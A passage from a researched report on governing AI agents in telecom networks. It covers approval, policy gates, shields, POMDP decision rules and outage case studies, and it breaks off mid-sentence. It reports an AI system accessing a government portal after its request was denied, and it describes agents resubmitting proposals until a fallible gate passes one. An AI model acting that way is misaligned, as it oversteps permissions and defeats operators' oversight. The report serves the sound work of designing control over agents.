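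This argument is strong against text filters and single-step checks but weaker against a closed registry like Smith and Pai's. An agent with no tool for changing routing policy can't change it, however it came to propose the change. Smith and Pai's rate limits and ban on multi-step repairs also restrain harmful sequences.

Wu distinguishes control from intervention. Control sets an agent's boundary before it runs, including the actions it may take and the constraints it must respect. Intervention is an emergency measure against a running agent that has crossed a boundary, failed or become a risk. Engineers exercise control by writing a policy, but they still need to be able to intervene in cases the policy missed.

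The tools for intervention are crude. Operators can kill the agent's process, revoke its credentials or block its network access, and some software frameworks let them pause it. Usually the agent either runs or stops, and nothing saves the state of its work. Suppose an engineer kills an agent that has moved half the traffic off a link. The engineer must then work out from the network itself which traffic has moved, and whether to finish the job or undo it. Wu identifies several missing pieces:

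- a standard interface through which an authorised person outside the agent's own software can step in and be sure of a response;
- graded measures between running and stopped, such as redirecting the agent, narrowing its scope, suspending one task or rolling back its changes;
- a saved record of the agent's state, so that someone can resume or reverse its work;
- continuous monitoring that compares the agent's behaviour with policy and triggers a proportionate response.

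Wu would still bring people in at the end of a stage of work, when they have a complete plan to judge (see the section on human approvers). But OpenTelemetry, the usual standard for tracing what software does, has no way to mark a step as high-risk and waiting for approval. Gaps like this are a serious problem for policy control, because people who no longer approve actions need a dependable way to stop a bad one.

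### What operators let AI systems do

Deutsche Telekom has gone further than most in letting an AI agent act on a live network. Its RAN Guardian has run in Germany since November 2025, according to Geelen's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (2026). One part of the system searches public sources such as social media for upcoming events, and another estimates whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd. At the launch, Geelen explained that a third part carries out remedies, such as reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations.

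In its first month, the system triggered more than 100 remedial actions at Christmas markets, or about three a day. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites that served about 130 events, and adjusted the five that reached peak load. A person could easily have approved three actions a day, so the case for letting this agent act depends on speed. Deutsche Telekom reports that managing a major event now takes around a minute instead of hours, although at launch it described a smaller gain, from roughly an hour to a few minutes.

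Ahmed Hafez, who leads Deutsche Telekom's network strategy, said in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025) that the company's agents make most decisions themselves, but only from a finite list of actions it considers safe. People review the results and can stop the AI at any point, he said. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company is keeping human approval for critical changes as it extends agents from the RAN to the whole network. Policy governs the other actions. MINDR, Deutsche Telekom's system for finding and repairing faults across the RAN, transport and core, had passed the company's tests by early 2026, but its first production releases were still planned for later that year.

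*Where the agentic world kicks in* (Blackman, 2026) describes Verizon's plan for a sharper division of work, in which AI reasons across domains and takes action while the operator keeps control of intent, outcomes and guardrails. Much of this is still to come. Rule-based scripts made the 70 million changes of 2025, and Tenorio told Fierce Network that there were "no tokens in the loop", tokens being the pieces of text that language models process. Tenorio also showed a tool that repaired a simulated outage in midtown Manhattan in 90 seconds, compared with five to eight hours a year earlier. Verizon's *Architecting autonomy* describes a pilot whose agents change configurations, reset equipment, or open an urgent ticket when a fault needs a person.

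Verizon's scripts show that people can write rules once and let machines apply them millions of times. The scripts are weaker evidence for autonomy as Ericsson and Telstra define it, in which the machine also works out the steps.

Orange is more reluctant. Blackman reports in *We have some muscle* that Miguel Alvarez, who heads data and AI at Orange's business division, said in April 2026 that people would stay in the loop for configuration changes until AI was as reliable as a telephone network is expected to be. The division's network runs 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Alvarez considers an AI system that is right 99 times out of 100 not good enough. At that error rate, if each wrong change caused ten minutes of downtime, about 50 changes would use up the year's allowance on average. Alvarez also sees data, not the models, as the limiting factor,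 and the team spends more than half its time preparing, securing and governing it.

In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, who leads cloud and software engineering at Orange, describes a gradual path in which AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set boundaries and eventually coordinates work across domains. Operators have to earn trust and prove the business value at each step. Ensarguet also advises against using agents where they aren't needed. TM Forum's *Why Orange is treading carefully with agentic AI* says predictable, structured tasks don't need them, and The Mobile Network's *Agentic AI is about the shift from intelligence to autonomy* adds that unpredictable behaviour is much harder to justify in live operations than in research. "We don't want to be Level 4 everywhere", said Roberto Kung of Sofrecom, Orange's consultancy,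 in TelcoTitans' *Pragmatic Orange picks its way towards ‘high-value’ network autonomy* (2025).

Telstra's own tests are at an early stage. In March 2026, it announced a proof of concept in which an AI system detected and resolved an unplanned infrastructure outage in a live telecom cloud (Telstra, 2026). Ericsson (2026) reported in June that the TM Forum had validated NBN Co, a broadband wholesaler also based in Australia, at Level 4 for the assurance of a single service. NBN Co's system predicts when the service will degrade, finds the cause, and carries out a remedy or a rollback "without human intervention in the standard operational flow". That phrase leaves open who decides when something non-standard happens, which is when a dispute about authority is most likely.

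### The TM Forum's work on trust

A Level 4 rating indicates what a system can do, but an operator also needs evidence that it stayed within its limits. Pearce reported in November 2026 that the TM Forum wants to "turn trust into proof". It is hard to decide how much freedom to give an agent without proof of what it did, why it did it or whether it complied with the operator's limits. Pearce gives the example of an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied.

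Wu cites a TM Forum draft guide to intervention and control for agents, so the industry body is working on the same gaps. Ericsson and Telstra are also taking part in a TM Forum project that explores how software could detect, explain and resolve conflicts between intents. For example, an intent to save energy and an intent to keep calls clear may both be reasonable but require opposite settings on the same cell. If the project succeeds, operators could find contradictions in their policies before a network acts on them.

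### The vendors' interest in autonomy

Nokia and Ericsson have an obvious interest in this conclusion because they sell the kind of software that would replace case-by-case approval. Nokia calls autonomy inevitable and warns that the only real risk is moving too slowly while autonomy outpaces governance. But Nokia acknowledges in the same article that autonomy lets mistakes cause wider damage, which is surely a real risk too.

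The vendors reply that the operator would remain in charge. Nokia warns that operators could become dependent on whoever supplies the models, policies and maps of context that drive decisions, and recommends open standards as protection. Akhil Gokul of Ericsson told Fierce Network that where a model runs is a separate matter from who governs the network. Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung went further, arguing that operators should own the agent's cycle of reasoning, action and observation, along with its memory, tools and guardrails.

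Open standards make it easier to change supplier, but they do not show that a network needs autonomy. Operators' decisions are better evidence of whether it does. Telstra endorsed the strongest version of the argument, although it would save money if the argument were right. Orange has the same costs to cut but wants autonomy only where it is worth the money.

### States that nobody foresaw

A policy can name only the dangers its authors thought of. Ericsson and Telstra attribute this weakness to scripts, which prescribe steps for expected conditions. An intent prescribes an outcome, so the system can work out new steps when conditions change. Verizon likewise defines autonomy as the ability to handle complex situations that nobody programmed the system for.

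To do this safely, Ericsson and Telstra would give the system a "knowledge plane", a machine-readable record of the network's equipment, dependencies, constraints, policies and current state. The system would check each decision against this record before acting. According to TM Forum's *Telstra and Ericsson turn information into knowledge*, agents need this knowledge to find solutions safely.

The reply works only if the system can measure the outcome. Suppose the intent is that 99% of attempts to connect must succeed. A broken cell that records no attempts also records no failures, so nothing in its data violates the intent. Verizon had this problem with customers in Manhattan basements, whose failed attempts left no record in the network. It now collects reports that phones can send once they recover a signal. Without this new telemetry, a better policy would not have revealed those customers.

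Ericsson and Telstra partly allow for this. Their checklist for a good intent requires explicit, realistic and enforceable thresholds, a control loop that matches the pace of the problem, and realistic corrective actions. It also covers whether the task structurally requires human approval. Some tasks will fail these tests, and by the checklist's standards an operator should not hand them over to machines.

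Nokia's limits on scope and rate of change protect the network differently, because nobody has to identify the danger in advance. A rule that no more than 20% of a district's cells may sleep at once, for example, would apply during a football match, a flood or an event nobody foresaw. It would limit the damage but not prevent it, since the 20% could still include the only cell in a valley.

### Who answers for a permitted mistake

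When an engineer approves a change that causes an outage, the log shows who approved it. When a machine makes the change under a policy, one engineer may have written the policy, a supplier may have trained the model, and another company may have connected the two. Wu warns that responsibility becomes ambiguous in such cases, and that operators who buy agents from several vendors shift accountability outside the company in ways that are hard to enforce by contract. Çela (2026), in *AI-Driven Network Orchestration Under Partial Sovereignty*, observes that operators increasingly rely on AI systems they do not fully control.

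When Fierce Network asked who would be liable for an outage, Nokia and Ericsson said it would depend on the deployment, the contract, the authority given to the agent, the law and the facts. That is probably an accurate description of the law, but it gives little comfort to an operator. Both companies also stressed audit trails. An audit trail can show that a supplier's new model made a harmful change within the operator's limits, but the operator and supplier can still disagree about whether the model or the limits were at fault.

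Deutsche Telekom is firmer about responsibility when it sells agents to business customers. In its *What changes when AI no longer just answers, but takes action?* (2026), one of its technology chiefs says that an organisation using an agent cannot delegate responsibility to it, and must decide which tasks to automate and which controls to apply. The company's product can require human approval for particularly critical actions. Under this rule on responsibility, an operator that uses an agent answers to the customer or the regulator, and is left to recover its losses from the supplier.

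Ericsson and Telstra's checklist offers operators a practical internal remedy, which is to check that each intent has an accountable owner who is the right party to delegate it. A named owner could answer for the 20% limit on sleeping cells much as an approver answers for a single change. The owner would need the authority to withdraw the policy, and would need to be told when a supplier replaced the model that applies it.

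## Whether missing telemetry justifies withholding autonomy

A policy owner must decide what a machine may do when part of the network cannot be observed. Smith and Pai want an agent to do nothing when it is unsure, while Ericsson and Telstra stress the downsides of caution. Each position can be right for different actions, and a short calculation helps show which one fits a given action.

### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

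Suppose an AI system proposes an action that is useful unless a condition the system can't observe makes it harmful. Let *p* be the probability of that condition and *H* the harm if the action is taken under it. Let *W* be the harm from waiting for a person to decide, mostly the damage that the original fault does in the meantime, and let *q* be the probability that the person approves a harmful action.

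If the system acts alone, the expected loss is *pH*. If it asks, the operator always pays *W*, and the harm still occurs when the condition is present and the person misses it, so the expected loss is *W* + *pqH*. Acting alone is therefore better when

*pH* < *W* + *pqH*, which means *p* < *W* / ((1 − *q*)*H*).

This assumes that people never refuse a harmless action. If they sometimes do, the cost of those refusals belongs in *W*.

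Smith and Pai claim that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one, which in these terms means that *W* is small compared with *H*. If they are right, the limit on *p* is low but still above zero.

A careless approver raises the limit even though the action is no safer. Asking for approval achieves less because the approver would probably have approved the harmful action anyway. The operator may then do better to prohibit the action, an option this comparison does not yet include.

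The rule also treats each action separately, although one error can lead to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar formula that weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed, which can grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. If errors do not spread, the formula recommends reviewing everything when the harm exceeds the review cost and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, even a low-stakes agent needs some review. In the book's examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions without review. When the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%.

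### Resetting a session when the backup is out of sight

In one hypothetical case, a router's session with a neighbouring router is stuck, so some traffic follows outdated routes. Resetting the session clears the fault, but all the traffic has to use a backup path for about a minute. If the backup is dead, customers lose their connection. A monitoring server has crashed, so the agent cannot see whether the backup works.

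These numbers are illustrative, and the next section gives real costs. Suppose waiting for an engineer costs 20 units, a reset with a dead backup costs 5,000, and the engineer always catches the problem, so *q* = 0. The limit is then 20 / 5,000 = 0.004. If backups are down 1% of the time, which is above the limit, acting alone costs 50 units on average and asking costs 20, so the agent must ask.

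Now give the agent a probe, a test message sent along the backup path. It detects 90% of dead backups and never raises a false alarm. If the probe reports a healthy path, the chance that the backup is nevertheless dead is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.001.

This is below 0.004, so the agent may reset the session without asking.

The agent must still ask for human authorisation if the probe fails together with the path. Suppose the software that should send the test message returns the last good result whenever the path is down. The probe then reports that the path is healthy whether or not it is, so *p* stays at 0.01. A second reading helps only if a dead backup would produce a different result.

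The harm from waiting can matter as much as the telemetry. If the stuck session is dropping a hospital's traffic, *W* might be 200 instead of 20. That raises the limit to 0.04, so the agent should reset the session even though it still can't see the backup.

### When silence is a warning

The 1% figure applies only because the monitoring server crashed for reasons unrelated to the backup. When a fault cuts off the telemetry too, the gap is itself evidence. Suppose reports go missing from 2% of healthy backups and 60% of dead ones. Once a report is missing, the chance that the backup is dead is

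(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23.

The agent should then ask even if waiting causes a loss of 200. To use the rule, an operator therefore has to record why telemetry disappears, because a crashed server and a cut fibre both show up on the screen as missing data.

Complete telemetry doesn't bring *p* down to zero either. *CrossCheck* (2026) examined five years of major outages at a large cloud provider and traced more than a third to incorrect inputs to the controller that assigns traffic to paths. Because readings also go out of date, *WirelessOpsAgent* (2026) checks them again just before the agent releases an action. Operators can also try out changes on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. Belter and Głąbowski argue that a twin can predict what an action will probably do, but that this doesn't settle whether the action is acceptable under current conditions.

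### How hard it is to show that a small risk is small

The weak point of the rule is *p*, because it takes so many resets to estimate. By the 3/*n* formula from the section on fixed prohibitions, an operator needs about 750 harmless resets with the backup unseen to be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.4%. At one such reset a week, that takes more than 14 years. If one reset causes harm, the number needed rises to nearly 1,200. The 95% is how sure the operator is of its estimate, and the 0.4% is the risk it has decided to tolerate. *CORE-RL* (2026) explains this distinction in a method for certifying trained controllers.

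Current tests of network agents are far smaller. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents configuring a simulated network already full of other customers' services, and counted how often the agents damaged one of those services. No run did any damage, but there were only 4 to 20 runs for each type of interface and task. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a damage rate of up to 14%, and four with a rate above 50%. Bracciale and colleagues acknowledge this, and put the rate that operators need at around 1 in 100,000.

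One reason nothing broke is that the network kept customers' routing tables separate, so a clumsy change for one customer could not affect the others. The clean record is therefore due as much to this separation as to the agents, and would not carry over to equipment where customers share one set of firewall rules.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, and shows that what a test record with no successes proves depends on the conditions of use. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, this record shows, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only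 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test does not check this.

Testing the probe is much less work, because six deliberate tests can replace 750 resets. If operators already know that 1% of backups are down, a probe that detects just over 60% of dead ones is enough to bring *p* below 0.004. If engineers disconnect six backups on purpose and the probe catches all six, they can be 95% confident that it meets that threshold. However, the disconnections have to resemble real failures, including those that would also take down the probe.

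### The worst-case rule

Instead of estimating *p*, some engineers would apply a worst-case rule, which forbids an action if any state consistent with the system's readings would make that action catastrophic. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (2026) is similarly strict about AI agents in general. It argues that because nobody can observe everything, an agent's authority to act has to be built from what it can observe, and must fail explicitly when that is not enough.

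If an operator counts a reset with a dead backup as catastrophic, the two rules compare as follows:

| Situation | *p* | Limit | Expected-cost rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup unseen, waiting costs 20 | 0.01 | 0.004 | Ask | Do not act |
| Independent probe reports health | 0.001 | 0.004 | Act | Do not act |
| Probe that fails with the path reports health | 0.01 | 0.004 | Ask | Do not act |
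| Backup unseen, waiting costs 200 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Act | Do not act |

The last column never changes because a probe that misses one dead backup in ten cannot rule out a dead backup. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects to worst-case limits for this reason, arguing that a limit set before the system has observed the world blocks all but trivial actions.

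The worst-case rule makes more sense as *H* grows. If the harm is 10 million units and waiting costs 20, the limit on *p* is 2 in a million, which would take 1.5 million clean trials to establish. No operator will run that many, so in practice the system should not act alone under the expected-cost rule either. The worst-case rule is a good shortcut in that case, but for a harm of 5,000 units, using it mostly means ignoring evidence.

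### Models of decisions under partial observation

Both rules can be stated precisely using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines a POMDP by its possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward for each action. The controller never sees the state directly, so it uses its past observations and actions to calculate a belief, which is a probability for every state.

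If the controller takes action *a* and then observes *z*, its new belief in a state *s*′ is proportional to

*O*(*z* | *s*′) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

The sum is the probability of arriving in *s*′, given the old belief *b*. The factor in front is the probability of seeing *z* in *s*′. The example has two states, backup alive and backup dead, with beliefs of 0.99 and 0.01. A healthy report from the probe lowers the belief that the backup is dead to about 0.001, as calculated above.

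A POMDP also looks ahead, so it can estimate how much a piece of information would reduce expected loss. Without the probe, the agent's best choice is to ask, for a loss of 20. With it, the agent asks only when the probe reports a dead backup, which happens in 0.9% of cases, and otherwise resets the session at a small risk. This lowers the average loss to about 5.2, so running the probe is worth up to about 15 units. A POMDP can likewise count the loss of evidence against an action, as when a controller puts a cell to sleep and can no longer tell whether it was broken.

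Researchers have applied these models to systems much like telephone networks. *POMDP-Based Routing for DTNs with Partial Knowledge and Dependent Failures* (2025) uses one to route messages through networks whose links come and go, and where one failure makes another more likely. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) uses one to decide when to restart copies of a computing service without observing their health. The model penalises leaving a faulty copy alone, restarting a healthy one, and having so many copies down or restarting that the service suffers.

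The difficulty is that someone has to supply all the probabilities. Carr and colleagues note that even with a complete model, computing the best policy over an unlimited horizon is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case. Practical methods therefore approximate the best policy.

### Shields

A shield is software that restricts a learning controller to actions the shield has found to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) set out the method. The shield works from the controller's inputs and outputs, so engineers can use it with a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that somebody must supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

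Carr and colleagues combined shields with modern learning methods in settings where the controller cannot see the state. Their shield tracks which states are still possible, a set called the belief support, and ignores how probable each one is. A belief support is "winning" if the controller can be certain, from there, of avoiding every bad state and eventually reaching its goal. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that could follow is also winning. This is a worst-case rule that looks beyond the next step.

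The method needs a list of the transitions that can happen, but not their probabilities. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), the source of the method, stresses that the safe region does not depend on the probabilities or rewards. This helps an operator who knows that a backup can fail but not how often. It also means that the shield treats a 1% failure rate the same as a rate of 1 in a billion.

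A shield that only avoids bad states may end up blocking every action, which on a network would leave a worsening fault in place. Requiring the controller to be able to reach a goal, such as restored service, keeps it out of states where every action is blocked.

Carr and colleagues also tested whether better information could replace the shield. They gave some controllers the set of possible states as an extra input and left them free to choose any action. These controllers learned faster than those without the information but still made unsafe choices, so more telemetry is not a substitute for a gate. They give the example of a light switch that is safe to use unless there is a gas leak. Knowing that a leak is possible helps a controller learn to leave the switch alone, but doesn't stop it from pressing the switch before it has learned.

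The computation grows quickly with the number of possible states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps it manageable by building the shield from smaller shields, each of which tracks a limited set of states.

### Shields on networks and infrastructure

Most shields for infrastructure still assume that the state is known. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each proposed action from the grid's current state and blocks any that would overload a line. If a reading is wrong, the simulation starts from the wrong state.

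Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RDZ*, took a similar approach on a real 5G test network that shared its frequencies with an emulated satellite ground station. Language-model agents found the cause of interference and proposed remedies, such as leaving part of the radio channel unused. A separate gate calculated how much interference would remain and rejected any remedy that would exceed the limit. The calculation was simple because switching off part of the channel removes the interference measured there. Afterwards the system measured the interference again. The gate needed one current, calibrated reading of the quantity that could do harm, but not most of the rest of the network's state.

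*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) plans for partial observation by modelling the defence of an industrial plant as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds a shield that checks each action against the current belief about the system's state. If an action fails, the system falls back on a harmless one, such as keeping its present settings or only watching more closely.

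A shield that blocks every prohibited action produces a clean record no matter how many the controller proposes. *FAROS* (2026) describes a controller that divides radio capacity between network slices and executed no prohibited actions in its tests. The paper notes that this result follows from the enforcement and is not evidence that the controller learned to be safe.

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the fullest application of the worst-case rule to infrastructure. It considers a database with a primary copy, which accepts changes, and two replicas. The primary stops answering, either because it has crashed or because a network fault has cut it off. Promoting a replica restores service if the primary has crashed, but if the primary is still running, promotion creates two primaries that accept conflicting changes.

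The gate keeps a list of possible fault states and allows a change only if it is safe in every state still on the list. It removes a state only when enough readings from separate failure domains (sources that don't fail together) contradict it. In the worked example, these sources are the database connection, a separate management link that reports on the machine's power, and a store that records which copy of the database is in charge. Five AI agents that all cite the silent database connection count as one source. When no change is safe in every remaining state, the gate sends a read-only probe or refers the case to a person.

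Comparing the states two at a time isn't enough. Suppose actions *a* and *b* are safe in one state, *b* and *c* in another, and *a* and *c* in a third. Every pair of states shares a safe action, but no action is safe in all three.

He and Yu wrote 36 test incidents, nine of which had a safe fix. The gate allowed five of these fixes without probes and all nine with them. In the 31 incidents that fitted the gate's assumptions, a majority vote of five agents with the same telemetry made unsafe changes in six, while the finished gate allowed none. An earlier version allowed one because it combined two readings as if they described the same moment, although the system had changed between them. In an early pilot, the gate was so strict that it blocked all 19 useful actions along with every unsafe one.

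The other five incidents were designed to break the gate's assumptions, for instance by leaving the true fault off the list, and the gate allowed an unsafe change in all five. Worst-case reasoning covers only the cases someone has listed. It also still requires judgements of probability, because how many separate readings are "enough" depends on how many sources the operator thinks could be wrong at once.

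### When two states look the same

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every gate, whatever its method. Take two states, and an action that is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. Let *α* be the gate's risk of passing something unsafe in the second state, and *β* the chance that it blocks the action in the first. Let *δ* measure how different the gate's information is in the two states, from 0 for identical to 1 for never overlapping. Then

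*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

If the readings are identical, a gate that allows 95% of resets when the backup is live will also allow at least 95% when it is dead. The 90% probe gives *δ* = 0.9, so a gate that always allows safe resets will let through at least a tenth of the dangerous ones. These limits apply to any language model with the same readings, however capable it is.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to handle limited observation under a worst-case rule. Engineers can design the network so that the dangerous state can't arise, for example by adding a second backup. The system can take only actions that are safe whether or not the network is in the dangerous state. Or it can hand over to a fallback that engineers have certified separately. Better observation then lets the system do more, but its safety doesn't depend on it.

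They also warn about retries. Suppose a gate wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals, and an agent keeps submitting new ones until one passes. If the errors are independent and every proposal is unsafe, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. An operator that estimates *p* from single proposals will therefore set it too low. The gate can avoid this problem by working out the whole set of safe actions first and letting the agent choose from it.

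### Which no-go zones the argument supports

A no-go zone adds the option of leaving the job to an engineer. Let *D* be the total cost of having the engineer do it by hand, including the delay, and assume that the engineer checks the backup first. A no-go zone is better than letting the AI act alone if *D* is less than *pH*, and better than requiring approval if *D* − *W* is less than *pqH*. With the original numbers and *D* = 40, it is better than approval only if approvers pass more than 40% of harmful resets. The section on approvers discusses how often they do. If they catch most mistakes, missing telemetry is a reason to require approval rather than a no-go zone.

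The restriction should also end when the evidence improves. After an independent probe reports that the backup is healthy, acting alone loses only about 5 units on average, while keeping the ban would waste 35. For actions like this one, the argument supports a temporary rule, such as no resets without approval until a separate source confirms that the backup is healthy.

Permanent bans must be justified by the size of the potential harm rather than by missing telemetry. The clearest case is a lockout from the management plane, where no realistic number of clean trials would justify letting the agent act alone. Perfect telemetry would not change this much, because the agent could still misunderstand it. The ban on changing management access therefore holds whether or not telemetry is missing, and the same is probably true of a ban on changing routing policy on a national network.

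*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes five criteria for how far to automate an action: how bad an error would be, whether someone can undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could shape the inputs. It ranks reversibility first. Missing telemetry mainly weakens the independent check, but it can also weaken reversibility, since an operator who can't see the damage won't know to undo it.

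This report finds no support for a general rule that AI systems must stop whenever telemetry is incomplete. Such a rule would forbid raising an alarm or sending a read-only probe, which do little harm whatever state the network is in. It would also forbid urgent repairs when delay would do more harm than the risk of acting. For the cell that reports zero phones, the same evidence can justify one action but not another. Putting the cell to sleep might cut off forty people or the only coverage in a valley, while waiting uses a little electricity, so the controller should not put it to sleep without evidence from another source. If the cell is already asleep and the controller has lost telemetry from its neighbours, waking it wastes a little power at worst, so the controller should wake it without asking anyone.

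## What outages show about the costs of acting and of waiting

The decision rule in the previous section weighs the harm from a wrong action against the harm from waiting, but its example used invented numbers. Inquiries into real outages provide better ones, because they record when a change was made, when engineers understood the fault and how many people lost service.

Inquiries can't show how often an action turns out to be harmful, because investigators study only the changes that failed, not the outages that automation prevented or the bad changes that an approver refused. Most of the cases below involve people or ordinary automation rather than AI. They are still useful for estimating harm, because a router that receives a bad command fails in the same way no matter who or what sent it.

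### Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian operator Rogers lost mobile, home-phone and internet service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator, traces the outage to one deleted filter.

Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, which carried both its mobile and its fixed traffic. At 4:43 a.m., engineers removed a policy filter from the distribution routers, which connect customers' access lines to the core. Without the filter, those routers copied full tables of internet routes from BGP into the protocol that Rogers' routers use among themselves. The core routers, which had no limit on the number of routes they would accept, ran out of memory and processing power and stopped carrying traffic within 15 minutes.

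Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk. Its scoring algorithm gave credit for earlier successes, so the rating fell to medium for later phases and to low for the deletion. A low rating meant no laboratory test, extra scrutiny or approval from senior staff. Five successful phases were weak evidence for that rating, because even if every phase had carried the same risk, five successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The risks in fact differed, and Xona Partners criticise the algorithm for ignoring the particular danger of changes to routing policy.

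The outage also cut engineers off from the equipment they needed to inspect. The management network ran over the core that had crashed, and the operations centre had no backup link from another company. Staff couldn't easily phone each other because most of their phones used the Rogers network. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers sent SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites. Engineers initially had no error logs, and they had made several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to reverse. They first concentrated on the core routers that had crashed rather than the distribution routers that were flooding them. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, and full restoration took about 26.

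Many customers couldn't call 911. The masts were still transmitting, so phones did not automatically switch to another network for emergency calls. Rogers took almost four hours to tell the companies that run the 911 network about the outage.

Twelve million customers lost service for 14 hours, a total of 168 million customer-hours, before anyone knew the cause. If the chance of such a failure had been only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would still have been 1,680 customer-hours. A laboratory test would therefore have been worthwhile unless the delay harmed customers more than that, and postponing one phase of an upgrade would probably have done them almost no harm.

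Once the core had crashed, waiting became the more harmful option, because each hour of delay could add as many as 12 million customer-hours of lost service. Rogers still let phones back onto the network gradually, because millions of them registering at once could have overloaded it again.

### Optus, September 2025

The Rogers outage was too complete to miss. At Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, most emergency calls from several regions failed on 18 September 2025 while ordinary calls kept working. The company took about 13 hours to realise that emergency calls were failing, according to the review its board commissioned from Kerry Schott, as quoted in The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*.

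TelSoc's *News and Events* reproduces an account of the review from the trade newsletter CommsDay. Shortly after midnight, engineers at Nokia, which runs network operations for Optus, locked a gateway in South Australia to prepare for a firewall upgrade. They did not divert its traffic first. Ordinary calls failed briefly, and then phones registered again through other gateways. Emergency calls to Triple Zero (000) did not recover in the same way. Of 605 attempts, 66 connected through other operators' networks, 84 connected by another path within Optus, and 455 failed.

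Optus's telemetry showed emergency calls only as a national total. If the affected regions normally make a tenth of the country's emergency calls and three-quarters of those fail, the national total falls by 7.5%, which could be mistaken for a quiet morning. Telstra runs the centre that answers Triple Zero calls, but calls that never reach the centre leave no record there. Its monitoring showed nothing unusual either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

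The Schott review found that two alerts went off after the firewall work began, although Optus had said in an early statement, among papers released by the Department of Infrastructure, that no alarms had alerted it. The first alert came within minutes, and Nokia dismissed it as a side effect of the planned change. After the second, about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Engineers also missed a rise in call failures that appeared in checks after the work.

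From 10:13, five customers phoned Optus to report that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff didn't escalate the reports because they were following a script about immediate danger. South Australia's ambulance service contacted Optus at 13:31. Optus then made test calls, declared a major incident, and told Nokia at 14:20 to unlock the gateway. Service returned within minutes. Optus had taken 13 hours to notice the fault and less than an hour to diagnose and reverse it.

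Even then, Optus did not know how much harm had occurred. At 14:52 it told the government that the problem was over and had affected up to ten calls, according to *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* by Chisholm, a senior communications official. Chisholm linked the outage to three deaths, while RNZ (2025), reporting on the later review, put the number at two. In July 2026, the Australian regulator took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call duties. ACMA (2026) gives the maximum penalty as A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total. The court has not ruled, and Optus (2026) said only that it was reviewing the claims.

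The outage also complicates the advice to choose caution when in doubt. None of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolating the equipment. This time, an engineer who had doubts about the procedure decided to isolate it "to err on the side of caution", which caused the outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) notes this irony and another involving a timer. Optus had shortened the time a phone spends attempting an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, to help certain phones retry after a failed call. During the outage, the shorter timer seems to have made it harder for phones to connect through another network. An agent following Smith and Pai's rule would leave the network alone when unsure, but an engineer or agent who believes isolation is the safe option will not recognise its risk.

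If Optus had unlocked the gateway at the first alert, it would probably have had to postpone one upgrade. Instead, it left the gateway locked, which blocked an average of about 33 emergency calls an hour. Most alerts during planned work may well be harmless, so always reversing the change would delay many upgrades unnecessarily, including some that fix security flaws. Those delays still seem worth accepting for equipment that carries emergency calls.

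### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Going back to an earlier configuration can be unsafe. On the night of 19 October 2025, automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS) replaced a current configuration with an old one and took down a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

Customers' software finds the database, DynamoDB, through a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these records, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Call two of the copies A and B. The failure went like this:

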